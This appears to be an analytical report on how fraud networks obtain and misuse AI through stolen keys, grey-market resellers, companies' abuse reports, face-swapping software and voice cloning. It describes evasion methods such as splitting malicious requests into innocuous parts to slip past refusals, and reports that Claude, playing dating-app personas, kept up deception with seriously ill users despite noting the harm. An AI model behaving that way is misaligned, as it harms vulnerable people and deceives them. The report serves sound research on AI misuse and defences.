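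Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the group into creators, who wrote the software; providers, who adapted it and supplied it to customers, often at several price levels; and users. The users typed requests into a simple program, and a server run by the group attached a stolen key and passed each request to Microsoft. Users made thousands of harmful images this way, including sexual images of celebrities. The group's software could also remove the hidden label that marked an image as AI-made.

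These are Microsoft's allegations in a civil lawsuit. Its public announcement attributes the access to credentials scraped from public sources, but according to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), filed the same day, exactly how the defendants obtained all the keys is unknown. The group's size is also uncertain. After the seizure, suspected members blamed one another in messages to Microsoft's lawyers. One accused rivals of running a service with more than 3,500 users, but that writer had an obvious reason to exaggerate.

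Buyers of a newer product must find their own stolen keys. In October 2026, Pogorelec reported that Bitsight had discovered an autonomous hacking tool for sale on a restricted forum. The buyer supplies stolen OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keys, sets a spending limit and gives the tool a list of targets. The seller doesn't run a model or pay for any AI use. He claimed that the tool had produced 1,072 findings on 199 computers, but those numbers come from his own dashboard and Bitsight could not verify them.

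Pogorelec writes that this arrangement sidesteps the provider's safety training, but a stolen key can't do that by itself, because the request still goes to the same model. The tool may also add a jailbreak, or the model may treat the work as legitimate security testing.

### Who pays

When a thief uses a stolen key, the key's owner gets the bill, at least at first. Okta cites three recent cases: a software architect with an unexpected $25,000 bill, an AI testing organisation that lost $600,000 in credits through one stolen key, and another organisation whose bill came to nearly $1 million. Such cases become known because they are extreme, so a typical loss is probably much smaller. Sysdig's best-known figure, more than $100,000 a day, is an estimate of what an attack on one victim could cost if the attacker used the most expensive models heavily.

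A fixed-price subscription limits the damage to the owner of a stolen account. Someone whose Claude account is stolen may notice only that he has reached his usage limit early. With free trials, the company that gave away the credit pays. Shared subscriptions are harder to judge because someone paid the official price, but the AI company has to serve dozens of heavy users for the price of one.

### What a buyer saves

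Sellers' asking prices vary, but they are nearly always well below the official ones. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* reports on services that resell Claude in China, where Anthropic doesn't offer it. These are the discounts with a reasonably clear date:

| What was on offer | Date | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google account with AI Ultra | June 2025 | $80, official price $250 a month (68% off one month) | Dupont and colleagues |
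| Access through the marketplace linked to server scans | January 2026 | 40–60% off | Cohen and Fogel |
| Claude through resellers in China | 2026 | up to 90% off | Tom's Hardware |
| Subscriptions and request packages | August 2026 | 70–90% off | Okta |
| Claude through Poison Claude | August 2026 | 85–95% off | Okta |
| GLM, an open-weight model | October 2026 | $0.053 per million input tokens, official price $1.12 (95% off) | Pogorelec |

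(A token here is a piece of text, usually a little shorter than a word. Providers charge separately for the tokens a customer sends and those the model writes.)

A month's subscription to Claude Max cost $200 in February 2026, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). With the discounts that Okta found, a fraudster would pay between $20 and $60.

He could instead rent a server and run an open-weight model on it. A server that can run one of the best open-weight models normally costs dollars an hour. If he kept it on for a 30-day month, $40 would cover less than 6 cents an hour, and even the full $200 would cover only 28 cents. He could save money by switching it off when he wasn't using it. At an assumed $2 an hour, $40 would buy 20 hours, but he would also have to set the model up and fix it when it broke.

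Paying a company to run an open-weight model is far cheaper for light use. At the official GLM price, $40 pays for about 36 million input tokens. Output tokens usually cost more, but $40 would still cover many thousands of scam emails. A fraudster who needs only a few dozen could write them with a free chatbot.

The discounts therefore matter most to people who use a lot of AI, such as programmers, hackers with autonomous tools and anyone making video. For someone who only writes scam messages, staying anonymous or getting back in after a ban is a better reason to buy an account. Heavy users also have little reason to run their own models at these prices. As long as stolen or subsidised access to Claude costs a tenth of the official price, renting a server will usually cost more, and resellers undercut even the official price of open-weight models.

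### When the buyer is the victim

Criminals also cheat people who buy stolen goods, since these buyers can hardly complain to the police. For example, Hughes and colleagues saw fake Claude upgrades on forums in 2026. Okta dealt with a similar seller, who wanted $40 in cryptocurrency for an account with an AI video service. He argued that an account he had created himself was safer because the service was more likely to shut down a hacked one. He supplied a login for a free trial and falsely promised that it would turn into a paid membership. BreachForums had already banned him for cheating customers.

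Other sellers deliver a different model from the one they advertised. Devtake describes a German audit of 17 resale services in which customers who asked for Claude Opus, then Anthropic's strongest widely sold model, often got falsely labeled answers from a cheaper Claude model, Qwen or GLM. Devtake is a weak source, but Tom's Hardware and Okta also report that resellers substitute models. Customers would find this hard to detect, because a cheaper model can also write a good email.

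This also makes advertisements poor evidence of which models offenders use. Someone who thinks he has bought Claude may be using an open-weight model, and would call it "Claude" if he described his work on a forum.

According to Tom's Hardware, some resellers in China also sell customers' requests and Claude's answers as training data for other AI models. An offender who buys access to stay anonymous may therefore be giving a record of his crimes to someone who sells such records.

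### How to count stolen access

Many customers in this trade do nothing criminal beyond the way they get their AI. Okta thinks the Chinese-language market is much larger than the English-language criminal one, and many of the Chinese-language market's customers are programmers who can't buy American models legally. Even in the Storm-2139 case, Microsoft found three users who had broken into its service but did not appear to have made anything its rules prohibit.

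There is also little direct evidence that people use this access for fraud. The users Microsoft accused of making harmful content were making sexual images, and Bitsight's example is a hacking tool. Schematical suggests that people probably use stolen credit to run scams on the elderly, but that is a guess. The sales figures show that fraudsters could easily get access this way, but not how many do.

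When an offender misuses a stolen ChatGPT or Claude account, it counts as misuse of a closed model from a compliant provider, even though the provider has the account owner's name instead of the offender's. In the timber supplier example, the man posing as the supplier might use an architect's stolen account to request the note about new bank details.

Identity checks at sign-up do little to stop the use of stolen keys, because the keys belong to real customers. Microsoft's service had stricter checks than most. Businesses had to meet eligibility criteria and give accurate names and contact details, and the companies whose keys Storm-2139 used had presumably done so. Microsoft also lets some approved customers loosen its content filters or switch off its abuse monitoring. A key stolen from one of them could give the thief the same privileges, although Microsoft doesn't allege that this happened.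 When Microsoft confirms abuse, it normally emails the customer, which at least alerts the victim to the problem.

Sign-up checks are more likely to stop accounts registered in bulk. In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some new customers for a government ID and a live selfie. Devtake reports that suppliers respond by paying people in poorer countries to pass the checks, at less than $30 each. That is more than Poison Claude could earn from $100 of credit, so a check can make a cheap account unprofitable even if it doesn't catch anyone.

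Stolen access also overlaps with the other routes. Storm-2139's service was a wrapper that ran on stolen keys. Its customers were using a criminal AI service, while Microsoft saw a set of hijacked business accounts. Counting it under both headings would overstate the total. The hijacked servers that Cohen and Fogel describe don't match the usual picture of either stolen access or self-hosting. The model is often open-weight, but the offender hasn't downloaded anything, and only the business that left its server open could notice the misuse.

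## What do AI companies' own abuse reports reveal?

AI companies can read what offenders typed into their models, which forum posts and sellers' price lists don't show. OpenAI began publishing cases of misuse in February 2024, and Anthropic and Google now publish regular reports too. These reports are the most direct evidence that organised fraudsters use closed models. But the companies catch only some offenders and choose which of those cases to publish.

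### How the companies find and count misuse

OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks by October 2025, about two a month, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). A network here is a set of accounts that seem to belong to one operation. The total includes networks used for propaganda, hacking and government surveillance as well as fraud. OpenAI often describes a network's accounts only as "a cluster" or "a small set", without giving the number.

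OpenAI looks for patterns of behaviour across many requests and also follows outside leads. WhatsApp alerted it to one scam centre, and another group happened to text a scam to one of OpenAI's own investigators.

Anthropic says on its *Threat Intelligence* page that it finds cases through detection tools, its enforcement team, partners and public sources. It separately analyzed 832 accounts that it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Those accounts could belong to far more or far fewer than 832 people, because several people can share an account and one person or group can use many. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes one account that a reseller shared among more than a dozen unrelated customers. In the same report, the company accuses the Chinese AI developer Moonshot of using a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts.

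Google draws on a wider range of sources. For the May edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), its threat intelligence group used Gemini, its own research and the work of Mandiant, a Google subsidiary that investigates break-ins for the victims, so Google can learn about an attack from the victim as well as from the attacker's Gemini account. The November edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) also covers misuse of other companies' AI tools. In February, Google (2026) reported that fraudsters were using AI to create "super-realistic phishing scams" and that it had disabled accounts associated with misuse.

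Microsoft took its Storm-2139 case to court, where defendants can challenge the evidence in ways that nobody can challenge a company's own report. But the case concerned sexual images, not fraud.

The companies leave a good deal out of their public reports. Anthropic's report on a set of fraudulent apps omits technical details that the company gave Apple and Google, and it doesn't name the other AI companies whose models the apps used. OpenAI blacks out parts of the screenshots it publishes. Both companies mostly summarise offenders' requests instead of quoting them, so outsiders can seldom judge how suspicious the wording was.

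The frauds in these reports vary much more than the ways they use AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a group that approached American men in their forties who had medical jobs by replying to their posts about golf. OpenAI's *Operation “Wrong Number”* (2025) describes a task scam, in which victims pay to unlock earnings that don't exist. The scammers, who were probably in Cambodia, used ChatGPT to write short job offers in six languages, including Swahili and Haitian Creole. The June 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* also covers deceptive employment schemes. Anthropic (2025) covers a store for stolen card data, a romance-scam bot and services that supply synthetic identities.

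### Four fraud operations

In February 2026, OpenAI reported on a group, very likely in Cambodia, that ran a fake dating agency for Indonesian men. The group used ChatGPT to write advertisements, which it targeted at men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. A link led to a chatbot that ran on an OpenAI model with instructions to act as a flirtatious receptionist. The chatbot sent the men to Telegram, where human scammers used ChatGPT to write and translate their messages. A "mentor" then pressed each man to complete a series of increasingly expensive tasks, such as buying a VIP card or paying a hotel deposit. Once he had sent as much money as he could, the scammers blocked him.

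Much of what the group asked for could have come from a small marketing company. The group wanted help connecting its software to OpenAI's API, updating a website and translating between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff. Other requests revealed the scam, such as one for daily reports with a "kill" value for each target, the amount the group hoped to take in the final payment. At least one user who wanted tax advice gave "scammer" as an occupation.

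OpenAI thinks the group was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, but it relied mainly on what the scammers typed and couldn't verify their claims. In one letter, the scammers demanded 20.5 million rupiah to correct a data error they had invented. OpenAI converts this to $12,000, but at recent exchange rates it is closer to $1,200.

A second group, also very likely in Cambodia, targeted people who had already lost money to scams. It posed as at least six law firms offering to recover the money, and sometimes as the FBI's internet crime reporting centre. It told victims to pay a 15% "service fee" to receive their recovered funds, which did not exist. The scammers mostly used ChatGPT to translate messages to and from their targets, sometimes into "American English" or the style of a lawyer. Some also used it to make fake attorney registration records and a membership card for the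 New York State Bar Association. The FBI and at least one of the impersonated firms issued public warnings about this scam, so OpenAI's records are not the only evidence of it.

The third case began with a lead from WhatsApp. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in or around Poipet, a Cambodian city that news reports have repeatedly linked to scam compounds. Its members ran romance, investment and gambling scams, and posed as police officers to demand fines. They used ChatGPT to create personas, translate conversations, and make images of passports, legal notices and stock-purchase confirmations. OpenAI estimates from the scammers' messages that the network may have been in contact with hundreds of targets.

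People in scam centres also used ChatGPT to run the workplace. They drafted announcements, recorded salary deductions and disciplinary fines, and made job advertisements that promised flights, meals and visas. Some conversations mentioned detention and escape attempts, so some of the users may have been trafficking victims. No forum study has found similar records, because scam centres have no reason to post them.

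In the fourth case, Claude wrote the messages to victims with little human help. Anthropic found that an app studio in China had used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play many of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 Claude personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, an average of at most about 94 each. Users who used up their quota had to buy in-app coins to keep chatting.

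About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid per message, video call and social media follow. They did things Claude couldn't, such as appearing on live video to reassure a user. A small model from another company suggested replies for these workers to tap, and a third model made profile pictures.

Anthropic says that the instructions to Claude read like those for an ordinary role-play or companion app, and that no single exchange revealed the deception. That description is a little generous, since the instructions also told the personas never to admit they were automated and to deflect requests for video calls. But companion apps often tell a character to stay in role, so the instructions alone wouldn't prove fraud. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude noted the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character, including with people who had disclosed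 serious illness or acute distress.

The companies describe what these groups did in much more detail than how they found them:

| Fraud | What else the group used | Jailbreak described? | What led the company to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake dating agency | social media ads, Telegram, a fake dating site | no | not stated |
| Fake law firms | websites, ads, messaging apps, cryptocurrency | no | not stated |
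| Poipet scam centre | WhatsApp, Telegram, social media | no | lead from WhatsApp |
| Dating apps | other AI models, paid workers, app stores | no | not stated |

The dating-app studio got access to Claude through resellers in China. Anthropic says its general checks for account abuse often catch accounts like these. Those checks can stop a fraud without anyone recognizing it as fraud.

This case also provides direct evidence that fraudsters use resold access on a large scale, which the price lists for cheap accounts couldn't show. In a smaller example from Anthropic, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing company data and demanding payment, used one victim's stolen API key for about three weeks. During that time, one of them kept developing an online shop for stolen payment-card records.

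### Ordinary requests and openly harmful ones

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that scammers mostly used ChatGPT for fairly simple tasks such as translation. It uses the term "gray zone" for requests that could be innocent or criminal depending on the context.

One group of scammers used ChatGPT to translate a fake investment discussion from Chinese into English. They sent bulk text messages to American phone numbers, inviting people to WhatsApp groups whose names resembled that of a real investment firm. Anyone who joined would see half a dozen people discussing investments, including an "expert" and several investors with varying degrees of confidence. The scammers had invented all of them and submitted the whole conversation at once, so the request looked like it came from someone who wanted to read a group chat in English.

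Openly harmful requests fail more often, at least in hacking. OpenAI says its models consistently refused them, so hackers asked for harmless-looking pieces of code and probably put them together elsewhere. Anthropic saw the same pattern with an Iranian user who was building malware and fake login pages. Claude refused nine out of ten direct, plainly malicious requests, but its safeguards worked less consistently when the user split the job into smaller tasks.

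A fraudster who wants a translation or a friendly message doesn't need to split the request into harmless-looking parts. This supports the suspicion that forum discussions, which often focus on jailbreaks, give a misleading picture of how fraudsters use AI.

Forged documents are the main exception. Few people have an honest use for an image of a passport or a lawyer's membership card, yet OpenAI's models produced both. The users may have worded their requests cleverly, or the guardrails for such images may have been weak. OpenAI doesn't publish the prompts, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

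Fraudsters may still use jailbreaks, even though none appear in these four cases. Investigators write case studies about groups that used a model long enough to leave a substantial record. Someone who made one blunt request, got a refusal and went to another company would leave almost nothing to write about.

### Groups that used several models

The dating-app studio used different companies' models for different jobs, and Google found that the operator of Xanthorox had combined Gemini with other commercial products. In October 2025, OpenAI said it was increasingly seeing offenders who appeared to use more than one model. In one of its examples, a group wrote phishing emails with ChatGPT and asked it how to automate more of the work with DeepSeek, though OpenAI couldn't confirm whether the group did so. The group's targets, such as Taiwan's semiconductor industry, suggest espionage rather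 than fraud.

The clearest evidence of self-hosting also comes from a covert influence campaign rather than from fraud. OpenAI banned a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, which it refused to do. The user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The reports also described a much larger effort, with hundreds of staff and locally run AI models, most notably Chinese ones. OpenAI learned about those models only because the user had asked ChatGPT to edit the reports.

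Anthropic got a similarly limited view of a surveillance system in Mali. A consultant used Claude to design and build it, but the finished system ran on local models. Banning the consultant's account stopped his work with Claude but had no effect on the system.

These cases show that the maker of a closed model can sometimes detect that people are using self-hosted models, but only if they also use its own model. None of the four fraud cases includes a confirmed self-hosted model. The small model that suggested replies to the dating-app workers could have been open-weight, but the studio probably wasn't running it on its own machines, because Anthropic says it contacted the providers concerned.

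Some AI companies may also substitute one model for another, as resellers do. Anthropic accuses Moonshot of secretly forwarding customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as those of its own model, Kimi. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests in one ten-day period. It accuses DeepSeek of doing something similar to selected customers who used DeepSeek's models through certain coding programs. Anthropic competes with both companies, so it has an interest in accusing them. If the accusation against DeepSeek is true, some forum members who praised DeepSeek for its code may have been praising code that Claude wrote.

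### What the reports can prove

The companies' reports leave little doubt that fraudsters misuse closed models on a large scale, and that in these cases the model's maker was able to ban the accounts. The reports also cover groups that may be missing from the forum evidence. Hughes and colleagues suspected that professional groups don't discuss their work on forums, and the groups that OpenAI and Anthropic describe had departments, managers and staff records.

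The numbers in the reports are best read as minimums. For example, the figure of at least 25,000 people who talked to the dating-app personas in two weeks covers only one operation on one company's models.

OpenAI also estimates that people use ChatGPT to check for scams millions of times a month, up to three times more often than others use it to carry them out. OpenAI presents this as good news. The estimate also implies that people use ChatGPT to carry out scams more than 600,000 times a month, if "millions" means at least two million and the ratio is no higher than three to one. The 600,000 figure is rough, because OpenAI doesn't explain how it made the estimate or whether a "use" is a message or a whole conversation. It could also be much too low, because OpenAI probably doesn't count the scam messages that it mistakes for ordinary ones.

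AI companies' abuse reports can't show what share of AI-enabled fraud runs through closed models. OpenAI can't see Anthropic's users unless the two companies share information, and neither can see an offender who uses only a downloaded model. Changes in a single company's case count are also hard to interpret. If OpenAI reported twice as many scam networks next year, there might be more scammers, or its investigators might have become better at finding them.

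The cases that companies catch are also unusual. Anthropic says that its cases are not typical misuse and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. The groups in OpenAI's reports often made themselves easier to notice by using the same service for their scams, bookkeeping and staff reports. A fraudster who used an account once, to write a polite note about new bank details, would be very hard to notice. Reports based on detected cases therefore probably overstate the share of large organisations that reveal a lot about themselves among fraudsters who use closed models.

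The evidence of damage is weaker than the evidence of AI use. OpenAI repeatedly warns that its estimates of victims and income come from what scammers typed. Scammers have a reason to exaggerate when reporting to a supervisor, and supervisors may too when reporting to the boss. The FBI's warning provides some outside confirmation for the fake law firms, but OpenAI cites nothing comparable for how many people the fake dating agency cheated.

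AI made fraud cheaper in these cases, but it may not have determined whether the fraud worked. OpenAI found that AI-generated posts from the same batch could get tens of thousands of views or almost none, depending largely on which account posted them. It thinks targeted advertising did much to bring victims to the fake dating agency. The company has an interest in playing down its product's role, but the comparison of posts from the same batch supports its view.

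### Do the reports advertise the product?

AI companies, like security companies, have a reason to publish alarming findings. A report that criminals wanted a company's model and that the company banned them suggests that the model is powerful and that the company has the problem under control.

Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) announces the company's November 2026 findings and openly uses them to promote a security product that runs on Gemini. Anthropic makes the commercial connection more subtly. It stresses that offenders used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and that apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, nobody in the report had misused its most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. It partly credits their stronger safeguards. The claim means little for fraud, because scammers don't need a company's best model to write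 flirtatious messages on a dating app.

A company can also have a stake in the subject of its report. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June 2026, exposes accounts that spread claims that AI data centres raise families' electricity bills. OpenAI depends on data centres, so the report helps its side of the argument even if every detail is correct.

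But these reports contain much that a good advertisement would leave out. Anthropic didn't have to reveal that Claude kept up the pretence with seriously ill people, or that the operator of a banned reselling platform returned within days. Anthropic says it publishes the reports because it has a responsibility to disclose misuse, and because the details help other developers and governments recognise similar operations.

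This has worked at least once. OpenAI says that Anthropic's reporting allowed it to link a propaganda campaign on Claude to a group it had already banned from ChatGPT. Companies also share such information privately, but that doesn't help journalists, academics or the people scammers are targeting.

Offenders also learn from publicity. After people began discussing long dashes online as a sign of AI writing, a scam group in Cambodia asked ChatGPT to leave them out. This gives companies a good reason to withhold the exact signals that give a group away, but it doesn't justify withholding totals or dates.

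After OpenAI published the Poipet case, a reader of security expert Bruce Schneier's blog asked for some of those missing facts. Commenting on Schneier on Security's *LLM-Based Social Engineering Scams* (2026), he asked how long the scammers had used ChatGPT before the ban, how much they had paid OpenAI in subscriptions, and why the company had needed WhatsApp to alert it. OpenAI should have the first two answers in its account records, but its report includes neither.

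## Where do the fake faces, cloned voices and fake nudes come from?

The fraud groups in OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports used closed models to write messages and forge documents. But if a victim asks for a video call, a scammer needs software that changes his face while he talks. The best-known such product runs on the buyer's own computer and probably grew out of open-source programs, whose code anyone can copy and alter. Some ordinary commercial services will clone a voice for anyone who ticks a box. Fake nudes come from specialist websites, but in early 2026 people also made them with Grok.

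### What the software does

A live face-swapping program finds the face in each frame of a webcam's video. A neural network redraws it as someone else's face, keeping the expression, head angle and lighting, and the program blends the result back into the frame. The person at the other end sees what looks like ordinary video. Early deepfake programs needed hundreds of pictures of the target and days of training, but many newer ones need only one photograph.

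Voice cloning has changed in much the same way. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) traces it from systems that joined fragments of recorded speech, to neural models that needed separate training for each speaker, to "zero-shot" models, which can imitate a voice that was not in their training data. An important step was the speaker embedding, a list of numbers that describes how a voice sounds. The software computes this list from a recording, then reads any text aloud in a matching voice. Other programs convert a speaker's voice in real time.

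An AI calling tool can also hold a conversation with the victim. Speech recognition turns their words into text, a language model writes a reply, and a synthetic voice reads it out. The voice doesn't have to be a clone of anyone, since a scammer who claims to work for a bank only needs to sound like a bank employee.

An operator can buy or download each of these parts separately. A single phone call might combine a closed language model with a downloaded voice model, or a downloaded language model with a closed voice service, so it may not come from a single source. Whoever combines the parts often sells the result, as operators of criminal chatbots do.

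### A new face for $1,998 a year

Haotian AI is a Chinese face-swapping program advertised by its sellers on Telegram. The journalist Joseph Cox obtained a copy after messaging the sellers for weeks. In 404 Media's *‘HELLO BOSS’*, he describes a Microsoft Teams call with a man whose face had been replaced with Cox's, including his stubble and the bags under his eyes. The man pinched his cheek, covered his nose and stroked his chin, and the fake face stayed intact. Putting a hand in front of the face used to be a good way to expose a live deepfake, so people who still rely on that test may be fooled.

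Cox sent the sellers a selfie, and they had his face ready the same day, according to Huxiu's *“崩老头”屹立在AI 风口之上* (2026), a Chinese account of his investigation. Customers can also choose a ready-made face. A subscription costs $1,998 a year, a custom face costs another $498, and the program needs a computer with a good gaming graphics card. Huxiu also reports that Xception, a deepfake detector, classified nearly every sample as real. Xception is an old design, though, and newer detectors may do better.

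Haotian AI's income is unusually well documented for this market. Its cryptocurrency wallets took in more than $4 million from October 2023 onwards, and nearly 2,000 people bought the software. (Huxiu's headline presents the $4 million as annual income, but the article gives the longer period.) The total works out at about $2,000 per buyer, roughly the price of a one-year subscription, which leaves almost nothing for renewals or custom faces. Many buyers may have stopped subscribing after a year, or may have joined recently. The program could still have far more than 2,000 users, since one customer might be a scam compound with many staff.

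Haotian AI claimed to have "hundreds of programmers and dozens of servers" in an advertisement quoted in Frank on Fraud's *Haotian AI*. If that means at least 200 programmers, the traced income would have paid each of them about $600 a month, with nothing left for the servers. The sellers may have other wallets, but the claim is hard to believe. According to 404 Media's findings, extracted in beSpacific's *Inside the Chinese Realtime Deepfake Software Powering Scams Around the World*, Haotian AI is "likely based on open source face swap tools", which would make it cheaper to build, and its real value lies in its technical support.

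"Likely" is weaker than the proof ThreatDown found for Kriminal, but 404 Media did have the program itself. The explanation also fits what the sellers charge for. For $1,998, a fraudster can have someone else install a face-swapping program, make it work with his video calls and fix it when it fails. He could download a free one, but he would have to do that work himself.

Buyers of criminal chatbots also pay mainly for convenience, but chatbots and face-swapping programs differ in who could stop their misuse. Google could disable Xanthorox's accounts because the chatbot sent requests to Gemini. A face-swapping program on a buyer's own computer sends nothing to an AI company. The seller can refuse to renew the buyer's licence, and the companies that carry the calls could look for signs of a swap, although WhatsApp's encryption prevents it from watching its users' calls.

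The same gang may depend on a closed model for everything except the fake face. Huxiu also describes a program called KT, which connects to GPT and other models. It lets a scammer pose as, for example, a Singaporean woman or a Texas rancher and chat with more than a hundred people at once. If a gang used KT with GPT and then switched to Haotian AI for video calls, OpenAI might notice the messages but would not see the calls.

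Romance fraud is an obvious use for both products, since someone who has been chatting for weeks will eventually want to see the other person. South China Morning Post's *Fake Dubai prince scam* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report, describes fraudsters who use live face-swapping to pose as Prince Hamdan of Dubai, known as Fazza. The prince appears in plenty of photographs and videos they can copy, and the scam is common enough that there is a petition protesting it. Hughes and colleagues also count some kinds of romance scam among the few areas where generative AI has had a real effect on the cybercrime underground.

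The forums that Dupont and colleagues read contain little about these tools. DeepFaceLive, an open-source face-swapping program, and a product called DeepfakeSoft each came up in only one or two of their 50 threads about criminal products. Haotian AI isn't among the 27 products they list, even though it had been on sale for well over a year. This is probably because the trade happens elsewhere. Haotian AI is sold mainly through Chinese-language Telegram groups, while most of the threads in the study came from forums whose members mainly speak English or Russian.

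### Shopping for a scam

Many sellers of face-swapping software also use guarantee marketplaces. These are online services, mostly in Chinese, where vendors advertise and the marketplace holds the buyer's payment in escrow until the seller delivers. *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (2026), given to a US Senate committee, describes the two largest, Huione and Xinbi. Burns Koven works for Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments. Vendors on these marketplaces sell face-altering software alongside lists of potential victims, web hosting, social media accounts and help with money laundering.

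Huione's marketplace effectively shut after the US Treasury cut it off from the American financial system and Telegram removed some of its accounts. Its vendors carried on elsewhere with little interruption because most already advertised in several places. Closing a marketplace is less disruptive than closing a wrapper's account with its only AI supplier, because the vendors keep their software and customers.

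The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) has followed this trade for several years. For an October 2024 study, it mapped thousands of online groups, forums and marketplaces that served criminals in the region (UNODC, 2024). JURIST's *UNODC report reveals Asian crime syndicates exploit advanced tech* (2024) reports that UNODC found a 600% increase in deepfake-related content connected to crime. The figure counts content, so like some of the forum figures, it may partly measure how often sellers repeated their advertisements.

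Estimates of losses are much larger, but they cover scams of every kind, including ones that used no AI. The 2024 study estimated that scams cost victims in East and Southeast Asia between $18 billion and $37 billion in 2023. Fortune's *U.N. reports Southeast Asia's criminal networks are using tech* (2026) gives UNODC's figure for 2025 as $88.3 billion to $114.1 billion. The difference between the two ranges isn't a reliable growth rate, because they may also cover different victims. The newer report describes criminal networks that reach far beyond Asia.

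### Do scams that buy AI make more money?

Payment records can connect a scam to a particular AI vendor. Cryptocurrency transactions appear on a public ledger called a blockchain, where anyone can see money move between wallets but not who owns the wallets. The company Chainalysis identifies some owners from other evidence. If a wallet that receives victims' money also sends money to a face-swap seller's wallet, Chainalysis can record that the scammers bought from an AI vendor.

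Burns Koven told the Senate that scams with such a link took an average of $3.2 million each, about 4.5 times the $719,000 average for the others. Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses* reports the same comparison from Chainalysis's published research. The linked scams also took a median of $4,838 a day, compared with $518, and received an average of 35.1 payments a day, compared with 3.89.

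These figures show that some large scams pay AI vendors, but not that AI made those scams large. A gang with a hundred staff takes in more money than one person working alone, and it is also more likely to buy software. It can easily afford to, because a year of Haotian AI would cost less than 0.1% of $3.2 million. Chainalysis puts 76% of the AI-linked scams in its category for scams with both high takings and many payments, as one would expect if mainly big operations buy these tools.

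Burns Koven's testimony also contains figures for scammers who bought other things:

| What the scammers bought | Takings compared with other scams | Average payment compared with other scams |
|---|---|---|
| Tools from AI vendors | 4.5 times | not stated |
| Social media accounts in bulk | 238 times | 2 times |
| Phishing kits | 688 times | 4 times |

The 238-fold gap between fraudsters who buy social media accounts in bulk and those who don't probably reflects the size of their operations more than the effect of the accounts. Bulk buyers are likely to be running large, organised scams, while the others are often running tiny ones. The same difference in scale could explain some or all of the much smaller gap between buyers of AI tools and everyone else. Many scammers probably also buy several of these products, which makes it harder to credit any one of them with the results.

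Chainalysis's method of finding these links may widen the gap further. A scam with more payments gives investigators more chances to identify its wallets and to find one that paid an AI vendor. Some small scams that bought the same software may be in the comparison group because nobody spotted the purchase.

Other scams in the comparison group used AI without leaving a trace on a blockchain. Burns Koven acknowledges that many scammers buy AI tools through ordinary payment channels, and a fraudster who uses a free chatbot doesn't pay anything. If AI increases takings, these hidden users would make the gap look smaller than it is. The AI vendors sell language models as well as face-swapping software, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the fake faces.

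Burns Koven argues that AI helps scammers manage more victims at once and makes their scams more persuasive. Her figures fit an increase in victims better than an increase in payment size. Dividing daily takings by the number of daily payments gives about $138 per payment for the AI-linked scams and $133 for the others. This check is rough because it divides a median by an average, but nearly all of the gap in daily takings seems to come from the number of payments. A gang with nine times as many staff could produce the same pattern without AI.

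A better test would follow the same scams before and after they first paid an AI vendor, and compare them with scams of a similar size that hadn't paid one. Dupont and colleagues are cautious about Chainalysis's results for a related reason. They say more data is needed to tell whether AI is changing online scams in general or only helping a small group of early adopters.

Headlines can turn figures like these into stronger claims. Burns Koven reports that cryptocurrency impersonation scams grew 1,400% in a year. The Next Web's headline, *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud*, links that growth to AI. But the impersonation scam that Burns Koven describes in most detail is a wave of text messages pretending to come from the American toll-road service E-ZPass. The group behind it used a kit that has hundreds of ready-made website templates and works without deepfakes.

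### Fake faces that only have to fool a computer

Banks and apps often ask new customers to look into the camera and blink or turn their head, to check that a living person matches the photo on the ID. Software may do this check without any human review, in which case a fake face only has to fool the software.

In June 2026, police in Jiaozhou, a city in eastern China, broke up a group that had allegedly used AI-generated videos of real people to register accounts and sell them. According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Netizens Face Escalating Cyber Threats as Fraudsters Deploy AI Face-Swapping* (2026), the group bought people's names, ID numbers and photographs for less than two dollars a person, then turned the photographs into videos of those people blinking and moving their heads. Police say it registered and sold more than 80,000 accounts on social media and video apps.

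The Record reports that UNODC found biometric data for sale in underground markets, along with personal information that helps criminals get past identity checks. According to Huxiu, Haotian AI's sellers launched a service aimed at banks' face checks in April 2026.

The Jiaozhou case also matters for AI companies because Anthropic now uses a similar check on some new customers. Suppliers reportedly pay real people up to $30 to pass the check. Buying a photograph for $2 would be much cheaper, even with the added work of making a video. But the Jiaozhou group got past the checks of Chinese social media apps, and Anthropic's may be harder to fool.

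Companies that run these checks can improve them. The Next Web cites research by Binance, the cryptocurrency exchange, which describes retraining its detection models against each new generation of fakes, though Binance has an interest in sounding confident about its own security. Still, a bank can change its check overnight, an option not open to a widow on a video call with a fake prince, who has to judge by what she can see and hear.

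### Cloning a voice by ticking a box

In March 2025, the American consumer group Consumer Reports tested voice-cloning products from six companies. *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* concludes that four lacked basic protection against cloning someone without permission. IT Brew (2025) reports that ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo asked testers only to tick a box or make a similar statement that they had the right to clone the voice. The voice sample could come from any TikTok or YouTube video in which the person spoke.

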